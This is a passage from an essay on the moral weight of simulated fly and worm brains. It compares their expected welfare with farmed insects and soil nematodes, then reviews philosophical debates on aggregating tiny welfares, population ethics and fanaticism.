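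The sign of the score doesn't mean anything either. In a helicopter-control project that Tomasik describes, the search gave each model a negative score based on how far the helicopter strayed from its target, with a large extra penalty for a crash. Adding a million to every score would have left the same models at the top.

A search could still produce more bad experience than good if failing at the task feels bad during the trial. A worm that never finds the salt might spend the whole trial in something like frustration, and early in a search most worms never find it. However, many of them fail because their circuits hardly respond to salt, and those worms seem the least likely to be frustrated. A search's high discard rate is therefore weak evidence that it produces more bad experience than good.

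### When nobody knows the sign

*The talker-feeler gap*, a forum post, goes further and suggests that we may be unable to know whether an AI system's feelings are pleasant or unpleasant. A system can pursue a goal very well without feeling anything, so any feelings it does have need not match what its makers call reward.

If a run is equally likely to be at −0.001 or +0.001, the expected total is zero however many runs there are. If the bad case is 60% likely, the average is −0.0002 per run, which cuts the thousand-card cluster's eight minutes of headache to about a minute and a half. Runs of the same model in similar conditions would probably turn out good or bad together, so the actual total could still be large in either direction.

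Tomasik thinks the uncertainty is a reason for caution before running vast numbers of learning programs, perhaps even those that receive only positive rewards. An average of zero doesn't support this by itself. But if suffering counts for more than equally intense happiness, as some philosophers whom Mogensen cites believe, the average becomes negative, which does support caution. If suffering counts double and both cases are equally likely, the average is −0.0005 per minute, half the figure in the headache example.

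## How do the totals compare with insect farms and soil worms?

Whether a few minutes or a few days of headache is a large total depends on what we compare it with. Insect farming is a natural comparison because people who work on animal welfare already argue from numbers there. Each insect may feel little or nothing, but farms hold a great many.

### How many insects do farms hold?

*Insects raised for food and feed* (Rowe, 2020) estimates that farms raise between 1 and 1.2 trillion insects a year, with 79 to 94 billion alive on an average day. The daily figure is much lower because most of the insects live for only a few weeks. It is also more useful here because it converts directly into insect-years, which we can compare with fly-years of simulated time. If 100 billion insects are alive on average, farms contain 100 billion insect-years of life each year.

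In a later comment, Rowe guessed that the industry had grown to at least four to seven times that size, because companies had opened so many new factories. The guess was based on a rough calculation by Sagar Shah of Rethink Priorities of how much capacity the companies' money could buy. Shah's finished model, in Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming*, gave a lower estimate. It starts from the money invested in farming black soldier flies and mealworms, the two insects that have attracted the most investment. It assumes that 15 to 40% of this money produces nothing and the rest takes two to seven years to become working farms. For 2025, the median estimate is 1.9 trillion larvae harvested and 142 billion alive at any time, with a 90% range from 26 to 564 billion alive. These figures exclude crickets, breeding stock and larvae that die before harvest.

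Hannah McKay, also at Rethink Priorities, used Shah's unpublished results for a slightly earlier date and got much lower midpoints of 472 billion killed a year and 38 billion alive. McKay's range for the number killed is 51 billion to 2.6 trillion. The midpoint for 2033 is 4.9 trillion.

These forecasts depend on an industry that has since struggled. The French mealworm company Ÿnsect, which had received over a quarter of all disclosed investment in insect farming, went into liquidation in December 2025. In AgFunderNews' *Judicial liquidation for Ÿnsect as insect farming sector ‘struggles to become competitive’*, Dustin Crummett of the Insect Institute says that insects cost 2 to 10 times as much as soy or fish meal. Another large French producer, Innovafeed, announced 60 job cuts in June 2026 after raising €51 million, according to Eurofound's *Innovafeed, Internal restructuring in France*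 (2026). Bambridge-Sutton (2026), in *Insect protein*, expects any future growth to come from animal feed, pet food and fish farming, because disgust has kept people from buying insects as food more than once or twice.

Some producers are still expanding. AgFunderNews' *Insect ag recalibrates after a brutal shakeout* describes an Entobel factory in Vietnam that makes 300 to 400 tonnes of insect meal a month. Shah's figures imply that a dried larva weighs about 57 milligrams, so the factory probably kills at least 63 to 84 billion larvae a year. But Entobel's output and the planned capacity of new plants in Tunisia and Finland add up to only about 12,000 tonnes a year, while Shah's median for 2025 requires 109,000 tonnes. Other producers must account for some of the difference. The model also estimates capacity without considering demand, and companies may not use all the capacity they build.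 Nobody has counted the larvae alive, but the number is probably nearer to 38 billion than to 142 billion.

### What advocates do with the numbers

Advocates often begin by comparing headcounts. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, noted that one new cricket farm in Canada could hold 20 to 29 billion insects, about as many as all the land vertebrates alive on the world's farms. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Insect farming factsheet* gives Shah's estimates of 1.9 trillion and 142 billion farmed insects worldwide but omits the model's wide range.

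The expected number of sentient insects is the headcount multiplied by the probability that each one is sentient. Rethink Priorities' early work gave silkworms, which are also larvae, an 8.2% chance of being sentient. For 142 billion farmed insects, that makes an expected 11.6 billion sentient ones, slightly more than the 10.1 billion chickens on meat farms in McKay's forecast. A chicken probably has much more at stake than a larva, so the two totals aren't equally important. And if one larva is sentient, most of the others probably are too, so the real number of sentient larvae is probably close to either zero or 142 billion.

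Some direct evidence supports the probability that insects feel pain. *Six-legged suffering* (Ireland, 2025) describes a 2022 review that applied eight criteria for pain to insects. Adult flies and cockroaches met six, more than some animals that British law already recognises as sentient. But the biologist Shelley Adamo argues that insects seem to lack a coordinated network linking the brain areas that process harmful stimuli, although researchers who mapped the fruit fly's connectome have since found connections between such areas. No study has conclusively shown that injured insects choose to take painkillers, which would be much stronger evidence of pain.

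So far, people have mostly multiplied the number of animals by the probability that they are sentient to argue for more research. McKay ends the forecast by calling for research into invertebrate sentience and welfare. In November 2026, the philosopher Walter Veit and 125 other academics and professionals asked the British government to set up a clear process for reviewing new evidence of sentience, and Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, gives insects as a case where the evidence is mounting. This is a modest use of the argument, because one needn't believe that farmed insects matter more than chickens to think that, with so many of them, it is worth knowing whether they can suffer.

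### Soil nematodes

The same reasoning applies to far larger numbers of soil nematodes, relatives of *C. elegans*. They make up 80% of all animals by number, according to *How do nematodes help plants and soils?* (Shaw, 2021). Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimated their number in 2019 at about 4.4 × 10²⁰, or roughly three billion for every farmed insect in Shah's median.

Sebo (2023), in *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, cites an estimate that the Earth has between 10²³ and 10²⁴ neurons, most of them in small land arthropods, fish and nematodes, and possibly most in nematodes alone. This is consistent with 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes having about 300 neurons each, or 1.3 × 10²³ in total. Sebo thinks a nematode is very unlikely to be sentient and would have very little welfare if it were, but that so many of them could still be important in total. Sebo suggests this may not matter in practice because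 we may have no idea how to help them. But that works only if our knowledge and power to help are zero, because if they are just very small, they are one more small number to multiply by the number of nematodes.

Grilo (2025), in *Debate*, applied the reasoning to real charities. The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how a charity's work changes the amount of land used for crops or grazing.
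2. Estimate how this changes the number of nematodes, mites and springtails in the soil. Grilo's best guess is that cropland holds fewer of them than the wild land it replaces.
3. Decide whether their lives are good or bad. Grilo's best guess is that they are bad, so that having fewer of these animals is an improvement.
4. Multiply the change in numbers by the welfare at stake for each animal. Grilo derives this from Rethink Priorities' figures and puts a nematode's range of welfare at about 6.5 millionths of a human's.

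Grilo estimates that charities that save human lives in poor countries benefit soil animals 87,600 times as much as they benefit people, because the people they save need food and the extra crops leave less room for nematodes. Campaigns for better conditions for meat chickens benefit soil animals 444 times as much as the chickens. By the same estimates, Veganuary, which encourages people to try a vegan diet, harmed soil nematodes about 3,600 times as much as it helped farmed animals. Grilo concluded that organisations using Rethink Priorities' figures should either take soil animals into account or explain why they don't.

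Bob Fischer and Duffy, two of the people behind those figures, replied that the method was never meant for nematodes. Fischer said it was for animals with good evidence of sentience, and Duffy said it was unsuitable for those without a complex brain or nervous system. Grilo asked why it should then apply to silkworms, at 8.2%, but not to nematodes, at 6.8%. Duffy, who has disowned the 6.8% figure, answered that Fischer considered adult insects the borderline cases and had included juveniles, such as silkworms, only to see what the model implied.

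A method that stops at adult insects excludes nematodes, but it also can't supply a number for insect farms, because nearly all farmed black soldier flies and mealworms are larvae. Another participant, Michael St Jules, tentatively gives mites, springtails and farmed larvae similar chances of being sentient, and thinks that anyone who counts the larvae should probably count mites and springtails too.

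St Jules doubts Grilo's conclusion for a different reason. Crops may reduce the number of soil animals, but death by pesticide could be worse than a natural death, and St Jules can't tell which effect is larger. Nick Laing, who puts a nematode's chance of sentience below 1 in 10,000, thinks their lives are probably good if they feel anything. If so, the population reductions Grilo counts as benefits would be harms.

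Grilo had put only a 58.7% probability on the interventions being good for soil nematodes. He argues that we shouldn't ignore an effect just because we don't know whether it is good or bad. In one example, a diet campaign is certain to help farmed animals by 1 unit, but it also has a 30% chance of harming nematodes by 1,000 units and a 20% chance of helping them by 1,000. The expected effect on nematodes is a loss of 100 units, which far outweighs the gain of 1 for farmed animals.

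The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends entirely on the gap between 30% and 20%. In the real case, that gap comes from guesses about what a nematode's life is like, which have hardly any evidence behind them. A slightly different guess would turn the charities' enormous benefits into enormous harms. Joey Savoie, who runs the charity incubator Ambitious Impact, told Grilo that estimates this weak aren't enough to change his mind. Grilo replied that nobody's prior opinion about soil animals is very reliable either, so even weak evidence should have some influence. Since then, Grilo has become very uncertain whether farmland increases or reduces the number of soil animals, and mainly recommends more research.

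Laing and Duffy would also ignore nematodes, however many there are, because they are so unlikely to be sentient. This dispute is about how to make decisions, so better figures for nematodes wouldn't settle it.

### The three cases side by side

| | Farmed insects | Soil nematodes | Simulated flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 38 to 142 billion alive at once | about 4.4 × 10²⁰ alive at once | nobody counts the runs |
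| Time alive or simulated | 38 to 142 billion insect-years a year | about 4.4 × 10²⁰ worm-years a year | perhaps tens of fly-years so far; 1,460 a year from 1,000 graphics cards |
| Probability of sentience | 8.2% for silkworms; 45% for adult fruit flies | from under 0.01% (Laing) to 6.8% (since disowned) | from 1 in 140 million to 1 in 22, using partly invented inputs |
| Knowledge of what is good or bad for them | some, such as disease, overheating and methods of slaughter | very little; people disagree about whether their lives are good overall | almost none |
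| Who controls their number | farming companies, within the limits of cost and demand | nobody directly, though farming and other land use affect it | whoever runs the program |

### A full calculation

How many simulated fly-years would contain as much expected welfare as one year of insect farming? Here is one plausible set of inputs:

1. Farms contain 142 billion insect-years of life in a year, using Shah's median, which may be too high.
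2. A farmed larva has an 8.2% chance of being sentient, the same as a silkworm.
3. For the simulated fly, living flies have a 45% chance of being sentient. If they are, there is a 10% chance that a computer program could be too, and if so, a 1% chance that this model reproduces the right features. The product is 0.00045, or about 1 in 2,200.
4. Farmed larvae and simulated flies, if sentient, both have a welfare of −0.001 per minute, as in the headache example.

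The 10% and 1% are invented. Multiplying them by the 45% gives 0.045%, which happens to be the lowest p someone could hold while giving the sympathiser's inputs a 1% chance of being right, so it isn't especially unfavourable to the simulations.

The two totals are equal when

T × 0.00045 × (−0.001) = 142 billion × 0.082 × (−0.001)

The welfare figure is the same on both sides, so it cancels. Dividing 0.082 by 0.00045 gives about 182, so one year of a farmed insect's life counts as much as 182 simulated fly-years. Multiplying 182 by 142 billion gives a T of about 26 trillion fly-years.

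At 1,460 fly-years a year, the thousand-card cluster would take nearly 18 billion years to produce that much, longer than the universe has existed. Doing it in one year with the same kind of card would take about 1,500 times the electricity the world generates in a year. Even if special hardware could simulate the fly for 4 joules a second, the hopeful estimate from earlier, it would still take about 30 times the world's supply.

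Measured as time one person spends with a headache, a year of insect farming comes to 11.6 million years. A year of simulation on the cluster comes to just under six hours. A reasonable guess is that people have run 20 fly-years of simulation so far, which comes to less than five minutes.

Other inputs change T a great deal without closing the gap. With McKay's 38 billion insects, T falls to 7 trillion fly-years. With 142 billion insects and the sympathiser's 1 in 22 for simulated flies, it falls to 260 billion. Someone could favour the simulations further by combining 1 in 22 with the low end of Shah's range, 26 billion insects, and only a 1% chance that larvae are sentient. One year of farming would then equal about 5.8 billion fly-years, which would still take four billion graphics cards a year to simulate. The sceptic's 1 in 140 million raises T to more than a billion billion fly-years.

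The main calculation assumes equal welfare, but this matters less than whether the welfare is good or bad. Even if a simulated fly felt everything a thousand times as intensely as a larva, the calculation would still require 26 billion fly-years. But farmed larvae may have good lives, or simulated flies may. One total could then be good and the other bad, and the calculation compares only their sizes.

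Soil nematodes would far outweigh both farmed insects and simulated brains. Multiplying Grilo's welfare range for a nematode by 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes gives about 1.5 million times the total for 142 billion farmed insects, if each insect has 1.3% of the human welfare range, as Rethink Priorities estimates for the black soldier fly. The nematode total would still be much larger if it were cut a thousandfold. In a comment on *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, Grilo gets an even larger ratio, about two billion, by including ants, termites, springtails and mites and assuming that welfare rises with the square root of an animal's neuron count. The gap between living and simulated worms is wider still, because the repeated evolutionary search described earlier would produce only 160 worm-years.

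### How close is the analogy?

With the inputs above, a simulated fly-year counts for a thousandth of a living fly's year because of the combined doubts about computers and about the model. Neither doubt applies to farmed insects. They have bodies that can be injured and nervous systems that evolved to keep those bodies alive, and researchers can test how they respond to heat, wounds and drugs.

Insect farmers also have some ways to notice poor welfare. Ireland suggests monitoring injuries, disease, escape attempts, stress hormones and lifespan. Most of these signs don't exist for the standard fly model, which has no hormones and cannot fall ill or die. A programmer can read the voltage of every neuron at every moment, which no farmer can do, but nobody knows which voltages would indicate poor welfare.

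The strongest reason to take the simulations seriously despite their small total is that it could grow quickly. A new insect farm needs a building, feed and customers, and Shah allows two to seven years between an investment and the first harvest. Someone who wants more simulated flies can rent more computers the same day. But 20 fly-years would have to double about 40 times to reach 26 trillion. Doubling every year, they would get there in the 2060s, and electricity would run short long before then unless the hardware became far more efficient.

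Better models could narrow the gap without more runs. If researchers built a fly model that they were sure reproduced the right features, the 1% in the calculation would become 100%, which would have the same effect on expected welfare as running a hundred times as many of today's simulated flies. Such a model would probably need much more computation per second, so people would run fewer copies. Larvae can't be redesigned in this way, though further research may change our estimate of the chance that they are sentient.

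People also have far more control over simulations than over insect farms or soil worms. A programmer can end a run instantly, or disconnect the neurons that detect injury before starting the next one, so one person might halve the expected suffering of simulated flies in a few minutes. Doing the same for farmed insects would mean changing an industry. A company that closes an insect farm still has billions of larvae to kill or sell, and its customers may buy from another farm instead. Soil nematodes multiply whether or not people want them to, and a policy meant to reduce their number might increase it.

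## Can many tiny welfares outweigh a few large ones?

Every total so far depends on the assumption that enough tiny welfares can outweigh any large one. Many philosophers doubt that suffering adds up this way, even among beings who certainly suffer. To separate this doubt from doubts about sentience, we will assume for now that simulated flies definitely feel, though only a little.

Suppose a billion simulated flies, already running, are about to spend an hour in slight discomfort, and one person is about to spend an hour in severe pain. An engineer can prevent only one of these. In the units of the headache example, each fly's discomfort counts as −0.001 a minute. If severe pain is 100 times as bad as a moderate headache, the person's pain counts as −100 a minute. The flies' total is −1 million a minute, which is 10,000 times worse. If welfare simply adds up, the engineer should help the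 flies, though most people would surely help the person.

### From people to ants

The best-known objection to adding up welfare is about future populations. Derek Parfit raised it in 1984, and Sebo explains it with numbers. Suppose we can create one of two populations. In A, a million people each get a million units of pleasure over their lives. In B, two million people each get 999,999. Many people prefer B, because it has twice as many people and everyone in it is almost as happy. The same reasoning then favours four million people with 999,998 units each, then eight million with 999,997, and so on.

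After 999,999 doublings, each person has one unit of pleasure, and the population is a number with more than 300,000 digits. Its total pleasure is vastly larger than A's, so anyone who judges by totals must prefer it. A's total is a trillion units, so slightly more than a trillion people with one unit each would exceed it. This is what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people.

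Sebo's "rebugnant conclusion" replaces the barely happy people with small animals. The conclusion is that, other things being equal, we should create ants rather than humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total. The same reasoning applies to contented simulated flies. If a minute of a good human life counts as +1 and a minute of a happy simulated fly's life as +0.001, creating just over 1,000 continuously running flies would be better than creating one person.

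Sebo accepts in theory that many tiny welfares can outweigh a few large ones. He assumes classical utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and least pain in total, and gives two reasons for not abandoning it here. First, every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible. Second, we would probably dislike this conclusion even if it were true, because we are self-interested, favour our own species and the status quo, and are bad at grasping large numbers. He adds that a few beings with far greater capacities for happiness would see a population like ours as a repugnant conclusion.

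These biases are real, but they don't fully explain why people resist the conclusion. Parfit's original case contains only humans, so people who reject it aren't favouring their own species. Showing that an intuition is unreliable also only removes a reason against the conclusion. The reasons in favour still have to come from utilitarianism, and someone who finds the conclusion absurd may take that as a reason to doubt utilitarianism.

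In practice, Sebo doubts that we need to start replacing people with insects any time soon. Good lives are harder to ensure for insects than for people, partly because so many insects die young. How well any beings fare in the distant future may also depend on humanity surviving to look after them. He considers both points plausible but not decisive, since we may learn how to help small animals.

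The first point is weaker for simulations. Simulated flies don't have to produce thousands of young that die, and whoever runs the program chooses their conditions. Sebo expects that large networks of artificial minds could eventually contain many more happy beings than any biological population. But programmers can't yet deliberately create large numbers of happy flies if they can't tell whether a simulated fly is enjoying itself.

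### A hundred seats to one

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong think that Sebo and Jonathan Birch both stop short of what their principles imply. Birch holds that we must take "proportionate" precautions against causing suffering to animals that may be sentient, and wants panels of ordinary citizens to decide what is proportionate. The reviewers imagine a panel that gives each species seats in proportion to its population, probability of sentience and degree of sentience.

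There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If they have a 10% chance of having one-millionth of a human's sentience, they count for as much as

10¹⁹ × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 10¹²

or a trillion people. With about eight billion humans alive, insects would get roughly a hundred seats for every human one. An ordinary panel would never vote to demolish London to save the insects that die there each year. The reviewers ask what in Birch's principles, rather than in the voters' loyalty to their own species, would make that vote wrong.

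The reviewers criticize Sebo's book *The Moral Circle*, which gives several ideas a real chance of being right, including that every being with moral standing has an equal stake in life and that welfare adds up across individuals. If these ideas are all true, and insects have moral standing, a runaway trolley should hit a human stranger rather than two ants. Yet the book's practical advice is mild. Sebo recommends policies that benefit both humans and animals, and some sacrifices for animals while we still meet our own needs. The reviewers compare this to advising a murderous slave owner to beat his slaves slightly less often.

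The charge seems stronger against Sebo than against Birch. Birch's principles forbid causing needless suffering, but they don't say that small sufferings add up, so he could reject the seating plan. Sebo takes adding them up seriously. In his defence, he gives practical reasons for moderation and openly accepts the radical conclusion in his earlier paper. The reviewers acknowledge that several ideas can each have a real chance of being true even if their combination has little chance.

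Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong agree only that if certain widely held principles are correct, humans don't deserve the priority they usually get. We can't decide by logic alone whether to accept that conclusion or give up one of the principles. One of the two is tempted to accept it, while the other would rather replace or qualify any principle that leads there.

They also warn against avoiding the problem by saying that our sophisticated minds make our interests count for far more than an insect's. A being with a much more sophisticated mind than ours could claim the same priority over us, and it would be suspiciously convenient if the last important threshold of sophistication lay just below human beings.

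### Thresholds and a chain of small steps

One objection to adding up welfares is that some harms are so serious that no number of minor ones can outweigh them. The philosopher Dale Dorsey includes among these serious harms those that interfere with a person's major life projects, such as becoming a musician. Simulated flies have no life projects, so on this view no number of slightly uncomfortable flies could outweigh a ruined career. But an hour of severe pain usually doesn't ruin anyone's plans, so enough uncomfortable flies could still outweigh the pain of the person in the engineer's case, unless that pain had lasting effects.

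We could place the threshold at severe pain instead. The trouble is that we can get from severe pain to slight discomfort in small steps:

1. Start with five people in severe pain, at −100 a minute each.
2. Compare them with six people whose pain is 10% milder. The total is 8% worse, and it seems plausible that this really is worse.
3. Keep making the pain 10% milder and adding a fifth more people.
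4. After 110 steps, the pain is slightly below 0.001 a minute, the same as a fly's discomfort, and there are about 500 million sufferers for each of the original five.
5. If each group is worse off than the one before, the last must be worse off than the first.

Someone who thinks a fifth more people isn't enough to make up for the milder pain could double the number at each step. The chain would then end with about 10³³ sufferers for each original one. A billion flies would no longer outweigh the person, but some larger number would, and a threshold is supposed to rule that out.

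In *Still Lives for Headaches*, Schönherr (2017) uses a similar chain of harms that runs from an early death, through migraines on seven days a week, then six, then five, to a barely noticeable headache that lasts a minute. Anyone who denies that enough of these headaches could outweigh a death has to identify a step where one case of a harm is worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one.

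Schönherr tests Dorsey's line with an example. Bob wants to be a trombonist, but if Ann pushes one button, he will get headaches from the noise and have to take up the flute, his second choice. If she pushes a second button, everyone in the world will get headaches that fall just short of disrupting their main plans. If she pushes neither, both things will happen. It seems obvious that Ann should push the first button, even though Bob would then lose a life project and no one would lose one if she pushed the second.

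A defender could reply that the line is vague, like the line between short and tall. Schönherr doesn't think this helps, because the same problem arises in clear cases. A month of serious migraines for a million people clearly leaves their life projects intact, yet it is worse than Bob's change of instrument.

The remaining option is to deny step 5 and say that each group can be worse off than the one before without the last being worse off than the first. Some philosophers accept this, but it makes choosing very difficult. If the last group's situation is better than the first's, the comparisons form a circle, and for any outcome we try to avoid, another is worse.

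One could also reject the step in the chain where a fly replaces a person, by saying that a fly's discomfort matters less than an equal human discomfort. But if it matters a thousand times less, a thousand times as many flies would produce the same result. Only giving the fly no weight would prevent this, and that would deny that the fly is a moral patient.

A threshold also gives the person priority only if the flies' suffering is mild. Vinding (2022) points out in *Reasons to include insects in animal advocacy* that arguments from numbers need not assume that a great deal of mild suffering can be worse than extreme suffering. Someone who accepts a threshold could still count any simulated flies in extreme pain along with the person.

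### Counting only claims that are close enough

*Limited aggregation* also denies that tiny harms can outweigh a great one, but without a fixed line between serious and minor harms. Whether a harm counts depends on what else is at stake. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims. It works like this:

1. Everyone whose welfare is at stake has a claim to help.
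2. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain, and the worse off they would be without help.
3. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
4. We should do whatever satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, counting stronger ones for more.

Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, tests whether a claim is relevant by asking whether someone could permissibly put it before a stranger's stronger claim. A person may save themselves from paraplegia rather than save a stranger's life, but may not do the same to avoid a mild headache. On this test, enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh a death, but no number of mild headaches can.

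Many people share this pair of judgments. Voorhoeve reports a survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and philosophers, in which 64% said that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh a death but that no number of headaches could. Only 4% thought that enough of either could. Voorhoeve warns that the sample isn't representative, and it probably included too many people interested in the question.

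The philosopher Frances Kamm reaches a similar view about minor harms. Kamm argues that anyone who is otherwise fine has a duty to put up with a sore throat to save a life, so no number of sore throats can outweigh a life. According to Voorhoeve's *Why sore throats don’t aggregate against a life, but arms do*, Kamm has taken a stricter view even for serious harms, arguing that 10,000 cases of paraplegia can't outweigh a single death, which Voorhoeve finds absurd.

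In the engineer's case, limited aggregation seems to give the answer most people want. Nobody may leave a stranger in severe pain to avoid a discomfort a thousand times milder than a headache, so the flies' claims are irrelevant and the engineer should help the person. But the test doesn't fit flies well, because flies have no duties to strangers and a fly that puts itself first does nothing wrong. If we apply it literally, every fly's claim passes and all billion claims count. To get the intended answer, we have to imagine a person with as little at stake as the fly.

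The rule has another odd result. Suppose that a claim is relevant if it is at least a hundredth as strong as the strongest competing one. The engineer can spare a billion flies a discomfort of 0.001 a minute, or relieve 100 people of a faint ache of 0.05 a minute. A fly's claim is a fiftieth as strong as a person's, so it is relevant, and together the flies' claims far outweigh the people's. Then the engineer gets a third option, to relieve one person of a pain of 3 a minute. The flies' claims are now far too weak to be relevant, but the faint aches are still relevant and add up to 5, so the engineer should help the 100 people. Adding an option that the engineer doesn't take has reversed the choice between the flies and the 100 people. Voorhoeve considers the objection that priorities shouldn't depend on the available alternatives in this way, but doesn't think it defeats the rule.

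Joe Horton has raised further problems about combining groups and making successive decisions. On some versions of limited aggregation, two groups that would each lose separately can win when combined, even if the groups that beat them are combined too. Hart argues in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* that this isn't fatal. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies to the problem about successive decisions by rejecting the principles Horton uses to link them. These replies may succeed, but each makes limited aggregation more complicated.

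*The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (Lohmar, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to the idea that many tiny welfares can outweigh a few large ones. Many small animals may have such a narrow range of welfare that even the greatest possible benefit to one of them is tiny compared with saving a human life. If tiny benefits never count against large ones, no number of these animals could outweigh one person.

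Lohmar rejects this principle by imagining a species whose members can each gain a million times as much from being saved as any human can, so that even saving a human life is a tiny benefit by comparison. Under the principle, we should save one member of this species rather than a billion people, although saving the people would do a thousand times as much good in total. That seems clearly wrong, and the judgment is harder to dismiss as bias than our reluctance to put ants first, because we have little self-interest in rejecting absolute priority for a species that doesn't exist.

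Lohmar concludes that some benefits to animals with little welfare can outweigh a human life, but that human headaches can't. One could hold both views by comparing each harm with the worst that the sufferer's own kind can feel. The billion flies might then outweigh the person if −0.001 is close to the worst that a simulated fly can feel, but might not if it is the fly's equivalent of an itch. The engineer would need to know how bad a fly's experience can get, which nobody knows.

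### When the flies don't exist yet

The engineer's flies were already running, but most decisions about simulations concern whether to create flies at all. Helping an existing fly makes that fly better off, whereas if nobody starts a run, no fly misses out on a good hour.

Many people think there is a strong reason not to create a miserable being but no reason to create a happy one just for its own sake. On this view, someone can object to a billion slightly unpleasant runs without having to mass-produce pleasant ones, which the simple formula for expected welfare seemed to require. But if happy lives never count in favour of creating a population, they can't make up for even a few miserable lives in it, and it becomes hard to justify having another generation of people.

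If a programmer makes a simulation's conditions more pleasant before starting it, the result may be a different fly rather than the same fly with a better life. Lohmar notes that improving animals' conditions on a large scale often replaces worse-off animals with better-off ones. He doesn't think this should matter too much, because climate change policies also affect which people will be born.

Some theories of population avoid the repugnant conclusion by judging a world by its average welfare instead of its total. A trillion barely happy people would then be much worse than a million very happy ones. But in the fly case, averaging gives tiny welfares far more weight than adding them up does. Suppose a world contains only eight billion people, each at +1 a minute. Adding a billion flies at −0.001 would cut the average to about 0.89, while one person's fall from +1 to −100 would lower it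 by only about a hundred-millionth. Creating the flies would therefore be nearly nine million times worse than the person's severe pain, and creating a billion slightly happy flies would be almost as bad.

Including living insects in the average changes the result again. The 10¹⁹ living insects would almost entirely determine the average, and adding another billion flies would hardly affect it. Whether to run a simulation would then depend on how many insects live in distant forests and how happy they are, though neither seems relevant to the decision.

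*Critical-level* theories add up welfare but subtract a fixed amount for each new individual, so creating someone is good only if their welfare is above that level. If the level is +0.1 a minute, a happy fly at +0.001 counts as −0.099, and a billion of them count as −99 million. Creating 900,000 people in severe pain counts as about −90 million, so on this theory it would be better than creating a billion slightly happy flies.

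Philosophers call this kind of result the *sadistic conclusion*, and it seems at least as bad as the repugnant one. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), a population economics paper, discusses an impossibility result suggesting that every rule for comparing populations of different sizes has an undesirable implication.

Creating a billion slightly bad runs is bad under the average and critical-level theories, as it is under the total view, so neither theory justifies dismissing those runs. Both theories can, however, provide grounds for rejecting the case for mass-producing happy flies.

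### Rights that don't add up

We could also stop weighing welfare and give every sentient being a right not to be harmed, even for the sake of much larger benefits to others. Rights of this kind aren't usually summed, so a billion flies wouldn't have a billion times the claim of one. Such rights give little guidance in the engineer's original case, where the question is whom to help. They matter more if the engineer would have to run the fly simulations to relieve the person's pain, perhaps to help doctors find a drug.

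If each fly has a robust right not to be harmed, the engineer may not start even one slightly unpleasant run, however much it would help the patient. Birch (2026), in *Ethics for a large sentient world*, calls the same problem for living animals the "insect challenge". Public health and farming both depend on harming insects, which robust rights for each insect would forbid. O’Brien (2026), in *Ethics for a tragic world*, notes that much of what we do would then be seriously wrong.

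*In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (Pepper, 2026) defends such rights, but Birch considers them untenable for individual insects and develops an alternative from Gandhi's ideas about nonviolence. On his account, insects have no right against harm that is necessary for human or animal health or for farming. A similar rule for simulations might permit a billion unpleasant runs if medical research needed them, but forbid even one done for fun.

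## Must a tiny probability times a huge number win?

Even if small harms add up, multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number can justify decisions that seem absurd. The usual example is Pascal's mugging, which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2007. In Sebo's version, a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to give you $20 tomorrow. You decline because you doubt the promise, and the stranger keeps raising the offer. If you think the chance of being paid is one in a billion, handing over the $10 is worthwhile in expectation once the stranger promises more than $10 billion. In another version, told in the philosopher Petra Kosonen's *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, the stranger offers to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension.

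Sebo's "Pascal's bugging" replaces the mugger's promise with living things. Suppose microbes have an astronomically low chance of being sentient, and would have hardly any welfare if they were. If there are enough of them, their expected welfare exceeds that of all larger animals, including people. The arithmetic is the same as in the mugging, where the promised happy days would certainly be good but will almost certainly never come. Here the doubt is whether the microbes, which certainly exist, feel anything. Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept the conclusion in theory.

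Simulated flies are more like the microbes than the mugger, because electricity costs limit how many simulations a programmer can run, whereas a mugger can promise any number. A common reply to the mugger is that bigger promises are less believable, so the probability may fall as fast as the reward grows. That reply doesn't work for simulations, because the number of runs is no evidence about what any one of them feels. If the probability that a run is sentient is one in ten billion, the expected suffering from a year on the thousand-card cluster equals about five thousandths of a second of headache. At that probability, the flies could outweigh other concerns only with vastly more runs.

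### Ordinary risks and fanatical ones

People often act sensibly on low probabilities. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes Kayla, who has a cough that is probably an allergy but might be COVID. She misses her mother's birthday party to avoid infecting her grandfather, who will be there. She has very likely disappointed her mother for nothing, but she still seems to have done the right thing. Drunk driving is likewise wrong even if a particular trip has only a one in a hundred chance of killing someone.

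Fanaticism is the much stronger view that, however good a guaranteed benefit is, any chance of a large enough benefit is better, no matter how tiny the chance. Applied to harms, it means we should accept any amount of guaranteed suffering to avoid a one in ten billion chance of sufficiently greater suffering. One in ten billion is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 33 times in a row.

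Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* gives an example involving simulated minds. You can spend $2,000 on bednets and save one life for certain, or on research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives to run on computers in the distant future. Maximising expected value means choosing the research, even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

Whether concern for simulated flies is fanatical therefore depends on p. Someone who accepts the sympathiser's 1 in 22 faces an ordinary risk, like Kayla's, and can't dismiss concern for the flies as Pascalian. The fanaticism objection is much stronger at the sceptic's 1 in 140 million.

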